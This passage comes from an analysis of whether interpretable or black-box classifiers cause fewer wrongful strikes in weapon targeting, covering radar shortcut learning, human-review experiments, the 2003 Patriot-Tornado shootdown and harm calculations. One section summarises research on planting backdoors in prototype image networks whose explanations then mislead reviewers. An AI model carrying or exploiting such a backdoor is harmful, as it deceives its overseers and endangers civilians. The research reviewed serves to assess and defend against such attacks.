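The ordinary ATRNet-STAR test probably makes the shortcut easier to use, because Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 70 per cent of the images to training and 30 per cent to testing. Shaya warns that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in both sets. A network can then identify a vehicle partly by recognising the place where it was parked. A supplier could make the same mistake by randomly splitting the frames of one surveillance flight, and the test score would then be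 a poor guide to accuracy on the next flight.

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data before being adapted to a task. SARATR-X was first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and ConvNeXt on photographs. The two were about equally accurate on whole images in the ordinary tests. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 5.9 points higher on MSTAR and 4.2 points higher on ATRNet-STAR, so it extracted more information from the ground. On new scenes it was right in only 16.8 per cent of cases, or 26.1 per cent when it saw just the square around the vehicle. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that SARATR-X learned the texture of terrain during its first training, when it filled in hidden parts of radar images.

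### A lower test score and a higher field score

Restricting the network to the area around the vehicle lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on MSTAR and 3.5 points on the ordinary ATRNet-STAR test, but raised it by 8 points in new terrain. A ministry that compared the two versions only on ordinary tests would have seen only the loss.

The benchmark results of Liu and colleagues contain larger reversals. HDANet (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*) separates the vehicle from the ground inside the network before classifying it. LDSF (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *LDSF*) combines visual features with information about how parts of the vehicle scatter radar waves. The table compares them with ConvNeXt, SARATR-X and ViT, a general image network. In the two right-hand columns, the test images show the vehicles from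 a steeper angle or a different side than in the training images.

| Network | Ordinary test | New scenes | Steeper angle | Different side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% | 39.9% | 26.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 43.1% | 21.1% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% | 22.5% |
| ViT | 76.4% | 12.9% | 30.4% | 29.0% |

HDANet was 6.9 points less accurate than ConvNeXt on the ordinary test and 17.1 points more accurate on new scenes, but 10.2 points less accurate when vehicles were viewed from steeper angles. Separating the vehicle from the ground helped when the ground changed, but not when the vehicle looked different. ViT had the lowest score of all ten networks on the ordinary test and the highest on vehicles viewed from a different side. A classifier's accuracy in the field therefore depends on which conditions change.

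None of these networks is interpretable. The results support restricting the information a model can use, which engineers can do with a black box by hiding part of the image. An interpretable model gains the same benefit only if its design excludes the shortcut. A rule list that receives only a vehicle's length, width and temperature can't use the colour of the soil, though soil may still affect the software that takes the measurements. The interpretable radar method of Wang and colleagues processes the original image, including the ground, so it could still use the shortcut. Its 99.96 per cent accuracy on MSTAR comes from the standard test, so the method needs the same masking checks before anyone treats that result as proof that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy.

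Shaya's 8-point gain is also limited as evidence. The square was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle measured 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground or shadow for a typical vehicle. A tighter mask might do better or worse. Shaya also placed the squares using boxes that people had checked. In the field, software would have to find the vehicle first, and its mistakes would reduce the gain.

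Even 30.8 per cent is a poor result, although the task was harder than most targeting decisions. The network chose among 40 vehicle types, including similar cars, and confusing two cars counted as much as confusing a car with a bus. The figure does not measure how often the network would confuse a bus with a tank.

### Unfamiliar angles and missing vehicles

A radar's depression angle, which is how steeply it points down, affects a vehicle's shadow and which of its parts reflect most strongly. To measure the angle's effect, Shaya trained the network on 230 images of each vehicle type and varied only the depression angles of those images. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

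Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees was 71.0 per cent accurate when tested at 45 degrees. When half its training images came from 15 degrees instead, accuracy fell to 63.9 per cent, because the network had fewer images from 30 degrees, the more useful angle. Shaya did not test whether more angles would help if each one had plenty of images. A military with few images of a new vehicle should still collect them near the angle at which it expects to use the weapon.

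Real image libraries are often complete for some vehicles and patchy for others. In another experiment, the network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and of the other 10 only at 15 degrees. It recognised those 10 types at 60 degrees only 9.0 per cent of the time, which was worse than the 22.4 per cent it achieved when trained without any 60-degree images.

The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of incomplete types to one of the 30 well-covered types, compared with 75 per cent for random guessing. It had apparently learned to classify anything seen from 60 degrees as one of the vehicles it had seen from that angle in training. Its accuracy on the well-covered types was 68.6 per cent, so a user who tested only those would have thought it fairly competent.

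If a military has radar images of enemy tanks from every angle but images of local buses from only one, a classifier trained on them might be more likely to mislabel a bus seen from a new angle as a tank. A military has an obvious reason to collect more images of tanks than of buses, but the size of this danger is unknown because Shaya used only civilian vehicles.

Shaya writes that such gaps produce confident misidentifications. The published figures show which type the network chose but not how high its scores were, so a strict score threshold might have caught some of the errors. Shaya proposes that software compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the nearest stored angle for each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst if the difference is large. A weapon with no analyst would have to hold its fire. This safeguard works with both black boxes and interpretable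 models.

### Finding a shortcut without reading the model

Shaya used two extra training runs for each test to expose the ground shortcut in a black box, without having to follow the network's computation. This weakens the argument that a military needs interpretable models to find such faults.

Rudin makes that argument with a medical example. A neural network for chest X-rays picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. Rudin says this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explained black box. But the researchers did notice it in their neural network.

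Masking is also limited, because it tests only for cues that the tester already suspects. Most engineers would suspect the ground around a vehicle, but fewer would suspect image compression, which misled a prototype network in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues. Compression affects the whole picture, so covering the vehicle or the background would not isolate it. A readable model can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. If a rule list included "average brightness of the image below 40", a reviewer would question why the model used brightness to identify tanks.

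When an image model begins with a deep network, its readable part may hide a shortcut. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment on concept bottleneck models in which researchers deleted the part of the picture that showed a named attribute, and the attribute's score kept 87 to 90 per cent of its value. Reviewers would not learn this from the attribute's name, so they should run masking tests on interpretable image models too.

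### Concept bottlenecks in bad conditions

One might expect a model that identifies vehicles by named features, such as turrets and tracks, to cope better with fog or a damaged camera than one that uses any pattern it finds. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three models that use named features on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) and 200 species of bird. They corrupted the photographs in ten ways, including blur, fog, noise, compression and missing lines of pixels, at five levels of severity.

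All three models used the same deep network, CLIP, to process the picture. For comparison, the researchers also trained a simple classifier directly on CLIP's output, without named concepts, so nobody could trace how it reached its answers. This classifier was the most accurate in every test. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the concept bottleneck models were, calculated from the published accuracies. The results for corrupted pictures are for medium-severity corruption.

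| Pictures | Model | Gap on clean pictures | Gap on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | DCBM | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Objects | LF-CBM | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Objects | PCBM | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Birds | DCBM | 5.6 | 24.0 |
| Birds | LF-CBM | 6.3 | 19.4 |
| Birds | PCBM | 3.7 | 8.3 |

Corruption barely changed the gap on objects but made it two to four times as large on birds. A ministry that measured a gap of 5.6 points on clear pictures could face one of 24 points in poor conditions. This is the opposite of the radar result, perhaps because the type of restriction differed. Hiding the ground removed a cue that failed in new places, while forcing CLIP's output through a list of concepts removed useful information and kept some concepts that were very sensitive to noise.

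The explanations also became unreliable. At the highest severity, the concept with the strongest score changed in an average of 82 to 91 per cent of the object pictures and 89 to 100 per cent of the bird pictures across the ten corruptions. In one example, scattered black and white pixels led a model to label a cockatoo as an egret, although a person could still see the bird clearly. The models still listed reasons for their outputs, without any warning that those reasons were based on corrupted pictures. For one of the models, a monitor that tracked the overall size of the scores would not have detected the problem, because only their order had changed.

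Because the models used separate concepts, Zhang and colleagues could partly repair them. They measured how far each concept's score moved under corruption, removed the least stable concepts and retrained the final step. For the model that did worst on birds, keeping only a quarter of the concepts raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 9.5 points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.5, but the model remained well behind the classifier without concepts. The researchers used the measurements to choose which concepts to remove and did not need to read the concepts' names.

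The experiments used artificial corruption and only one underlying network, so real fog or a failing infrared camera may have different effects. The results still give a buyer reason to doubt that named concepts make a model robust.

### Why the reply to gaming fails in war

An enemy will try to defeat a classifier. Zhou and colleagues include electronic jamming and deliberately altered inputs among the conditions that a radar recognition system should withstand. The ATRNet-STAR tests included neither. The team placed the vehicles itself and nobody tried to hide them, so accuracy in a war may be even lower than 22.8 per cent.

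Rudin responds to worries about gaming by arguing that a system people can game was probably badly designed. This makes sense for credit scores. A good score measures things that make someone creditworthy, so a borrower who pays off debts to raise the score becomes a safer customer, and the lender should be happy to publish the rules.

The reply depends on a link between an object's appearance, which is all the classifier receives, and what the object can do, which is what the attacker wants to know. Camouflage breaks this link by changing how a tank looks to a sensor without making the tank less dangerous. A decoy also breaks it, by copying a tank's appearance without its gun. Better design can make deception harder, but it cannot guarantee that the enemy must give up a real weapon to look harmless.

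Rudin's reply does hold for features that a weapon needs in order to work. If an air-defence rule reports fast, low-flying objects as cruise missiles, an enemy can evade the rule by flying the missile slowly or high, but the missile then becomes easier to detect or shoot down. Designers of interpretable models can deliberately choose such features, but these are easier to find for missiles than for parked trucks, whose size and shape may be the same whether they carry shells or flour.

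Correcting a model for enemy deception can endanger civilians. If soldiers disguise military trucks as civilian ones, engineers can restore the detection rate by widening the definition of a target, but the wider definition will also cover more real civilian trucks.

### Imitation, repair and secrecy

Explicit features are easier to imitate than those of a black box, which are not set out in a list that an enemy could learn. An enemy who learns that a classifier uses a certain length, width and hot spot knows what to change or copy and can check the result with a tape measure and a thermal camera.

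Explicit features are also easier to repair. If a decoy fools a rule list, engineers can see which rule applied, change it and work out which other objects the change affects. With a black box, they have to retrain the model on new images of the decoy, then test whether it learned the difference between the decoy and a real target or a new shortcut, such as recognizing the field where they photographed the decoy.

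Being easier to repair helps an interpretable model only if somebody notices the deception. A strike on a decoy leaves wreckage that people may later identify, but a hidden tank that the classifier misses may leave no record. The weapon also has to receive the corrected rule before the enemy changes tactics again. Interpretability is therefore likely to help more against decoys in a long war than against new camouflage in the first week. If the enemy can cheaply copy every feature that people can name, no new rule will help, but a black box might still detect a subtle difference.

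A military can keep a rule list secret, though some may prefer a black box because its secrets seem harder to steal. An enemy does not need to understand a black box to defeat it, because it can watch which vehicles the weapon attacks or experiment with a captured weapon. In Shaya's experiment, the network's accuracy fell from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent without any enemy action, so an opponent who knew nothing about the network could have benefited just by driving from open ground into a town.

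### Attacks on interpretable image models

Interpretable image models can also give a false sense of security. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes attacks on prototype networks that assume an attacker with full access to the model and its data, such as a dishonest supplier or a saboteur inside the project.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the stored bird parts in a bird classifier with parts of cars. The best version still identified 85.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 87.2 per cent before. In another version, the explanation displayed for one answer matched a bird's eye to a car's headlight. Anyone would notice that mismatch. More worryingly, the experiment implies that a network can be accurate even when its stored examples have little to do with how people recognise the object. If the stored parts had all come from birds, the display would have looked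 convincing whether or not it meant anything.

In another experiment, researchers planted backdoors in networks that classified skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor is a hidden response that changes the model's answer when a particular mark appears in the image. The attack succeeded in 75 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the task, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about five percentage points. The displayed explanation usually did not point to the mark. In a second version of the attack, the network displayed misleading evidence for the wrong answer.

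Inspecting the stored examples would not have exposed these backdoors, because none of those images contained the mark. This is a serious problem for a weapon review that relies on inspecting a classifier's prototypes. Reviewers would also need to know who had access to the training data and the finished model.

The same study casts doubt on a safety feature of PIP-Net, the prototype network that can supposedly abstain when it finds no confident match. When Baniecki and Biecek showed bird photographs to their medical versions of PIP-Net, the networks treated about 65 per cent of the birds as familiar input and never abstained. A military should not expect such a classifier to abstain when it encounters an unknown vehicle unless tests with such vehicles show that it does.

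Black boxes are vulnerable to backdoors too, so these results do not make them the safer choice. Baniecki and Biecek conclude only that prototype networks offer no stronger guarantee of correctness. They expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to attack in these ways, because people can compare a named concept with the picture, but they knew of no study that had tried to plant a backdoor in one. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which small deliberate changes to a picture altered the predicted concepts without changing the final answer. A short rule list leaves much less room for a backdoor, since reviewers can read every condition. But if a deep network supplies the measurements, an attacker could plant the backdoor there, and the rules would then be applied to a false length or temperature.

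## Whether people catch more errors with an interpretable model

An interpretable model prevents a wrongful strike only if somebody notices a wrong output and acts on it. An engineer can do this before the weapon enters service, and an operator can do it during an attack. An investigator can only find the cause afterwards and help prevent a repeat. In supervised weapons, much of the case for interpretability depends on the operator catching errors, although Wood expects operators to benefit little. Researchers have tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works, but the tests involved apartment prices, emails and birds, not military targets.

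### Four experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describe four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some people saw the formula and its output, while others saw only the output. Other groups used a version with eight variables, again with the formula shown or hidden. The predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the display.

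The formula is obviously flawed because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if the apartment has only one bedroom. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000. Anyone who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a price well below that. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

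| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of a visible model on correcting its large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US average | People corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

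The harm was consistent but small. The model's visibility accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers for the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment and about 3 per cent in the second.

Participants who saw the two-variable formula understood it well enough to predict the model's output much better than the others could. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. Having any model also made people worse at judging unusual cases. One real apartment with two bathrooms and one bedroom had sold for $649,000, but the two-variable formula put it at $1.19 million. People who had no model estimated its price more accurately than people who had one. An operator could likewise understand a classifier well and still accept a mistake they would have noticed without it.

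Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because the harm largely disappeared when a warning directed people to the layout. The researchers suggest that software should flag unusual cases, that people should record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that the model's workings should stay hidden until somebody asks for them. A military could apply all three to a black box as well, but only flagging unusual cases seems practical for an operator with ten seconds to decide.

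The participants were members of the public using one kind of formula, and the researchers caution that experts or people using rule lists might behave differently. Still, the experiments give a ministry good reason not to assume that a readable display will help its operators catch mistakes.

### Named attributes and prototypes

Newer experiments use the kinds of model that a military might choose for images. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

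The researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, to see only the model's label, to see the label and six named attributes, or to see both and be able to correct the attributes. The table shows the share of sparrows that each group classified correctly. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns, and rounding could put them off by four or five points.

| What people saw | All photographs | Model was right | Model was wrong |
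|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and attributes | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and attributes they could correct | 83% | 89% | 60% |

All three forms of AI support helped people when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with AI appear to have done worse than people without it, although none of those differences was statistically significant. A ministry that measured only the combined accuracy of operator and classifier would see it rise from 73 to 83 per cent and could miss this problem.

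The results for emails were more favourable to interpretability. When the model was wrong, people who saw its attributes were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. This is the clearest evidence that readable reasons can help people reject a wrong output, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. Being able to correct the attributes did not make people more accurate on emails.

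On the sparrows, people were right 88 per cent of the time when they changed at least one attribute and 79 per cent when they changed none. The people who used the controls may simply have been more careful, and about a third of participants in both studies never used them. Bogani and colleagues had also picked photographs in which all six attributes were clearly visible. A drone operator looking at a blurred vehicle often could not tell whether the model was wrong about the turret.

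*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which two groups of 25 people judged software that drives a simulated racing car. One group saw prototypes, which are stored example situations that represent the software's decisions, and the other saw a black box. When the software failed in unfamiliar conditions, the black-box group tended to overestimate its safety, while the prototype group's ratings were closer to the truth. Weapon operators need to recognise this kind of failure, so the experiment is worth repeating with more people and with military images.

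Reading a model's reasons also takes time. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that clinicians scoring sleep recordings were more accurate but slower with transparent AI support. The support was most reliable as a targeted quality check, a use that suits an analyst reviewing a target list better than a crew under attack.

None of these experiments involved military operators or measured decisions made within seconds. The evidence that interpretable models help operators in general is weak and mixed, and there is no evidence that they help soldiers in combat.

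### The Tornado that matched the rules

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot had used explicit rules to classify the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew fired under time pressure. The main public account is the summary of the official British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

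The Patriot's computer did not use a learned model. It compared each track with programmed criteria for a missile's flight profile and other characteristics, including failure to answer an identification signal. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features the computer analysed. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent towards its air base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

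Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers a coded radio challenge from friendly forces, should have prevented the mistake. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the crew did not know it was not answering. The Patriot crew could send the encrypted challenge but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.

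The crew had about one minute to decide. On their screen, a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged the track and got no answer. They could not easily check it against a wider picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. (The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, which may include steps outside the crew's minute to decide.)

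The crew saw a symbol rather than the criteria behind it, so the case does not test whether a readable display would have saved the Tornado. But it suggests a limit to how much such a display could help. If the screen had listed the reasons as "descending towards you" and "no answer to IFF", both would have been true. An operator can correct a model that reports a turret where there is none, but here the observations were accurate and the rule still misclassified the aircraft. To challenge the classification, the crew would have had to ask what else might descend like that without answering, and remember that friendly aircraft were landing nearby.

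They had good statistical reasons to ask. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units faced nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low error rate was likely to endanger friendly aircraft. The Board found that largely automatic operation and trust in software suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

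Operators given more control may not use it well. After the shoot-downs, the US Army began to teach crews how to question the Patriot's classifications. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, reports in *Patriot Wars* that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when a test departed from its script. He argues that operators need to know how the system's algorithms determine its actions, which an interpretable model would make easier to teach. But he also thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

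An interpretable classifier would not have addressed every failure that led Patriots to shoot down friendly aircraft. Days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Radar interference had produced a false missile track. In Hawley's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, but they were in automatic mode, so one fired. The officer needed to understand that mode and the effect of the order, and an explanation of the classification would not have covered either.

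Crews can also misread accurate information. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents and software development, points out that the display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. An engineer on the project had argued years earlier for displaying the rate of change. A ministry that buys an interpretable classifier therefore also needs to test the classifier's display with the people who will use it.

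### Engineers before the weapon enters service

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues spotted the bathroom flaw by reading their formula, and used the flaw to design the apartments that misled their participants. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The researchers were looking for mistakes and had no deadline, while the participants had to judge one apartment after another. Weapons engineers are in a similar position to the researchers. Engineers who read the Patriot's criteria alongside the planned landing routes could have asked which friendly aircraft would match the criteria.

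Few experiments have tested this kind of search. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people an explainable boosting machine that predicted bicycle rentals. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants studied its curves and received feedback on 16 practice cases. They then predicted rentals for new cases with an average error of 99, compared with 121 for the model. When asked where the model was badly wrong, they chose the right range of values 33 per cent of the time, about twice the rate of guessing.

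People can therefore find faults in a readable model, although these participants missed two-thirds of them. However, everyone saw the curves, so common sense and the feedback, rather than the curves, may explain the improvement. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) included a black-box group in a study of bicycle rentals. The average error did not differ significantly between people who saw the model's workings (108.75) and people who did not (115.90).

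Engineers have far more to check in an image model. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a tool for removing bad prototypes from an image classifier. The researchers asked paid online workers to remove prototypes that clearly focused on misleading patches in the pictures. The model had 1,509 prototypes and the task was supposed to take about 30 minutes, so a worker who checked them all would have had little more than a second for each. Weapons engineers could spend weeks on the task, but they would be looking for shortcuts much less obvious than these patches.

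The evidence that interpretable models help engineers catch more errors is strong only when the whole model is a short formula or rule list, because engineers can work out its mistakes directly from the rules. The evidence is weak for image models that begin with a deep network.

People also have to act on the faults they find. *Machine Failing* cites evidence that operational testing had already revealed that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy report, argues that opacity is a design problem and that certification should expose such problems before the military awards a contract. Certification would help only if someone had the power to withhold the contract until the supplier fixed the fault.

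### Investigators after a wrongful strike

Investigators have more time than operators. According to the UK Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, the Tornado investigation took 12 months. Because the Patriot's criteria were explicit, the inquiry could identify them as one of eight contributory factors and describe how to improve them. With a black box, investigators could have replayed the recorded track with small changes to see which changes altered the classification. They might have reached the same conclusion, but with no written rule to check it against.

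Both methods need a record of what the sensor detected. The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries, but the Defense Science Board wrote that the data on the Patriot incidents in general were often insufficient to establish the exact causes. An investigator can do little with a readable rule without knowing which measurements went into it. A ministry should therefore require the weapon to transmit or store its inputs, particularly if it destroys itself in the attack.

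A readable record can also mislead. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) describes a text classifier that uses visible weights to combine a language model's answers to named sub-questions. The same weights corrected a mistake in one example and caused a confident mistake in another, and a reader could trace how. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on different samples of the data, only five to seven of the ten weights stayed positive or stayed negative throughout. In a weapon system with a similar classifier, an investigator could correctly report that a criterion had counted towards "tank", even though a slightly different training set would have made it count against.

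There appear to be no experiments in which researchers give one group of investigators an interpretable model and another a black box, then compare how often each group finds the true cause of an error. The Tornado inquiry shows that explicit rules can make a cause easier to state, but one case cannot show how often this happens or whether engineers would then correct the fault before the next attack.

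## From an accuracy gap to civilian harm

If people catch more of an interpretable model's errors, better review could make up for its lower accuracy. The improvement needed depends on how many more civilian vehicles the interpretable model labels as targets than the black box does. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows the relationship.

### Counting wrongful strikes

In the earlier example, a road has 100 lawful targets and 900 civilian vehicles. A black box and an interpretable model each find 95 of the lawful targets. Every time a classifier reports a target, a reviewer either approves a strike or stops it. The catch rate is the share of false positives that reviewers stop.

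The black box wrongly reports 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles, or 18. Reviewers stop 20 per cent of those, which leaves an average of 14.4 wrongful strikes. In general:

wrongful strikes = civilian vehicles × false positive rate × (1 − catch rate)

The two classifiers do equally well when this product is the same for both. The number of civilian vehicles then cancels out, and the catch rate that the interpretable model needs is:

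1 − (black box's false positive rate ÷ interpretable model's false positive rate) × (1 − black box's catch rate)

The base rate of lawful targets therefore affects the number of wrongful strikes but not the catch rate at which the classifiers lead to the same number. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Case | Civilian vehicles reported by the black box | Civilian vehicles reported by the interpretable model | Wrongful strikes with the black box, 20% stopped | Wrongful strikes with the interpretable model, 20% stopped | Catch rate the interpretable model needs |
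|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 18 (2%) | 27 (3%) | 14.4 | 21.6 | 47% |
| Large gap | 18 (2%) | 90 (10%) | 14.4 | 72.0 | 84% |
| New terrain | 72 (8%) | 54 (6%) | 57.6 | 43.2 | None |

In the small-gap case, the black box is 97.7 per cent accurate and the interpretable model 96.8 per cent. The difference is only 0.9 points, but the interpretable model wrongly reports 50 per cent more civilian vehicles as targets. To make up for this, reviewers have to let through only 53 per cent of its false positives instead of 80 per cent.

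That is a big improvement, but it may be possible. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, the catch rates were 55 per cent with the label alone and 68 per cent with the attributes as well. At those rates, the black box would cause 8.1 wrongful strikes and the interpretable model 8.6, so better review would almost close the gap. But the same team's sparrow experiment showed no such improvement, so a ministry can't rely on getting one.

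With a large accuracy gap, reviewers would have to stop 84 per cent of the false positives, and no experiment on readable models has found an improvement close to that size. They would also have more alerts to review, because the interpretable model produces 185, counting the real targets, while the black box produces 113. A team that could spend a minute on each of the black box's alerts would have about 37 seconds for each of the interpretable model's.

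The new-terrain case assumes instead that the black box loses more accuracy than the interpretable model when conditions change. If so, the interpretable model causes fewer wrongful strikes (54 versus 57.6) even if its reviewers stop none of them. The evidence is mixed. Hiding the ground around vehicles helped a radar classifier in new scenes, but concept bottleneck models fell further behind black boxes when researchers corrupted photographs of birds.

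Most weapons would be used in both familiar and new terrain. Suppose the interpretable model is the one from the small-gap case and reviewers stop 20 per cent of false positives everywhere. For every 1,000 vehicles, the interpretable model causes 7.2 more wrongful strikes than the black box in familiar terrain and 14.4 fewer in new terrain. It therefore causes fewer wrongful strikes overall if more than a third of the vehicles are in new terrain. A ministry that expects to fight abroad, in places where it has few training images, should give the new-terrain results much more weight than one defending its own border.

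An unsupervised weapon has no reviewers, so both catch rates are zero and the classifier with fewer false positives causes less harm. Interpretability can then help only before launch. In the small-gap case, engineers reading the interpretable model would have to find and remove the causes of 9 of its 27 false positives to match the black box. If a single rule caused most of the 27, they might do this in an afternoon.

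### Rejected targets and longer wars

Reviewers can have a high catch rate without being able to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. If they rejected 47 per cent of all alerts at random, they would bring the interpretable model level with the black box in the small-gap case, but they would also reject about 44 of the 95 real targets. A ministry could reduce false positives and lose fewer real targets by raising the black box's threshold instead. Any trial of reviewers should therefore measure how many real targets they reject as well as how many false alerts.

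Rejecting real targets can also harm civilians. A rocket launcher that escapes may fire on a town, and an army that keeps its vehicles may fight for longer. Suppose reviewers reject 2 per cent of real targets with the black box and 10 per cent with the interpretable model, perhaps because they see more to doubt in its display. An extra 7.6 lawful targets then escape. If each leads to half as much civilian harm as a wrongful strike, the catch rate needed with the interpretable model rises from 47 to 61 per cent. If each leads to twice as much harm, even stopping every false positive would not make up for the escaped targets.

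Nobody knows the right figure, so people on either side can pick one that suits them. It might be negative, because strikes on lawful targets also kill bystanders. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is a reason to doubt that hitting more targets reliably shortens a war. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the campaign had struck 13,000 targets after a month with the help of AI-enabled software, but the fighting was still continuing in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. One war does not settle the matter, but a supplier who claims that a more sensitive classifier will save lives by ending wars sooner should have to produce evidence.

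### One flaw in every weapon

The calculation uses averages, so it doesn't show whether the wrongful strikes are scattered or have one cause. If 100 munitions carry the same classifier and it mistakes a certain type of bus for a troop carrier, all 100 may attack such buses on the same morning. A human crew with poor judgement would endanger only the vehicles it met.

Once noticed, a flaw that causes many errors is also easier to fix than many unrelated errors. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass each week, with the rates from the small-gap case, and that 15 of the interpretable model's 27 false positives come from one rule that matches the bus. The interpretable model causes 21.6 wrongful strikes a week, compared with 14.4 for the black box. After three weeks engineers correct the rule, and the interpretable model then causes 9.6 a week. By the end of the eighth week, it has caused fewer wrongful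 strikes in total than the black box.

The result depends on how quickly someone finds the fault and on the black box staying unchanged. If engineers could retrain the black box just as fast, the interpretable model would lose its advantage. In the first three weeks, the interpretable model would cause almost 22 more wrongful strikes than the black box, and a short war might end before the correction had prevented that many. A ministry could avoid some of this harm by suspending the classifier after the first wrongful strike on a bus, whichever kind it had bought.

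### The case for putting accuracy first

The best-known argument for choosing the more accurate system comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors should not generally prefer explainable AI to more accurate AI. A less accurate system leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for unnecessary tests. London considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will make up for these errors.

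London points out that doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because a theory predicted this would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed the theory was false. In such fields, London trusts careful tests of what works more than explanations of why it works.

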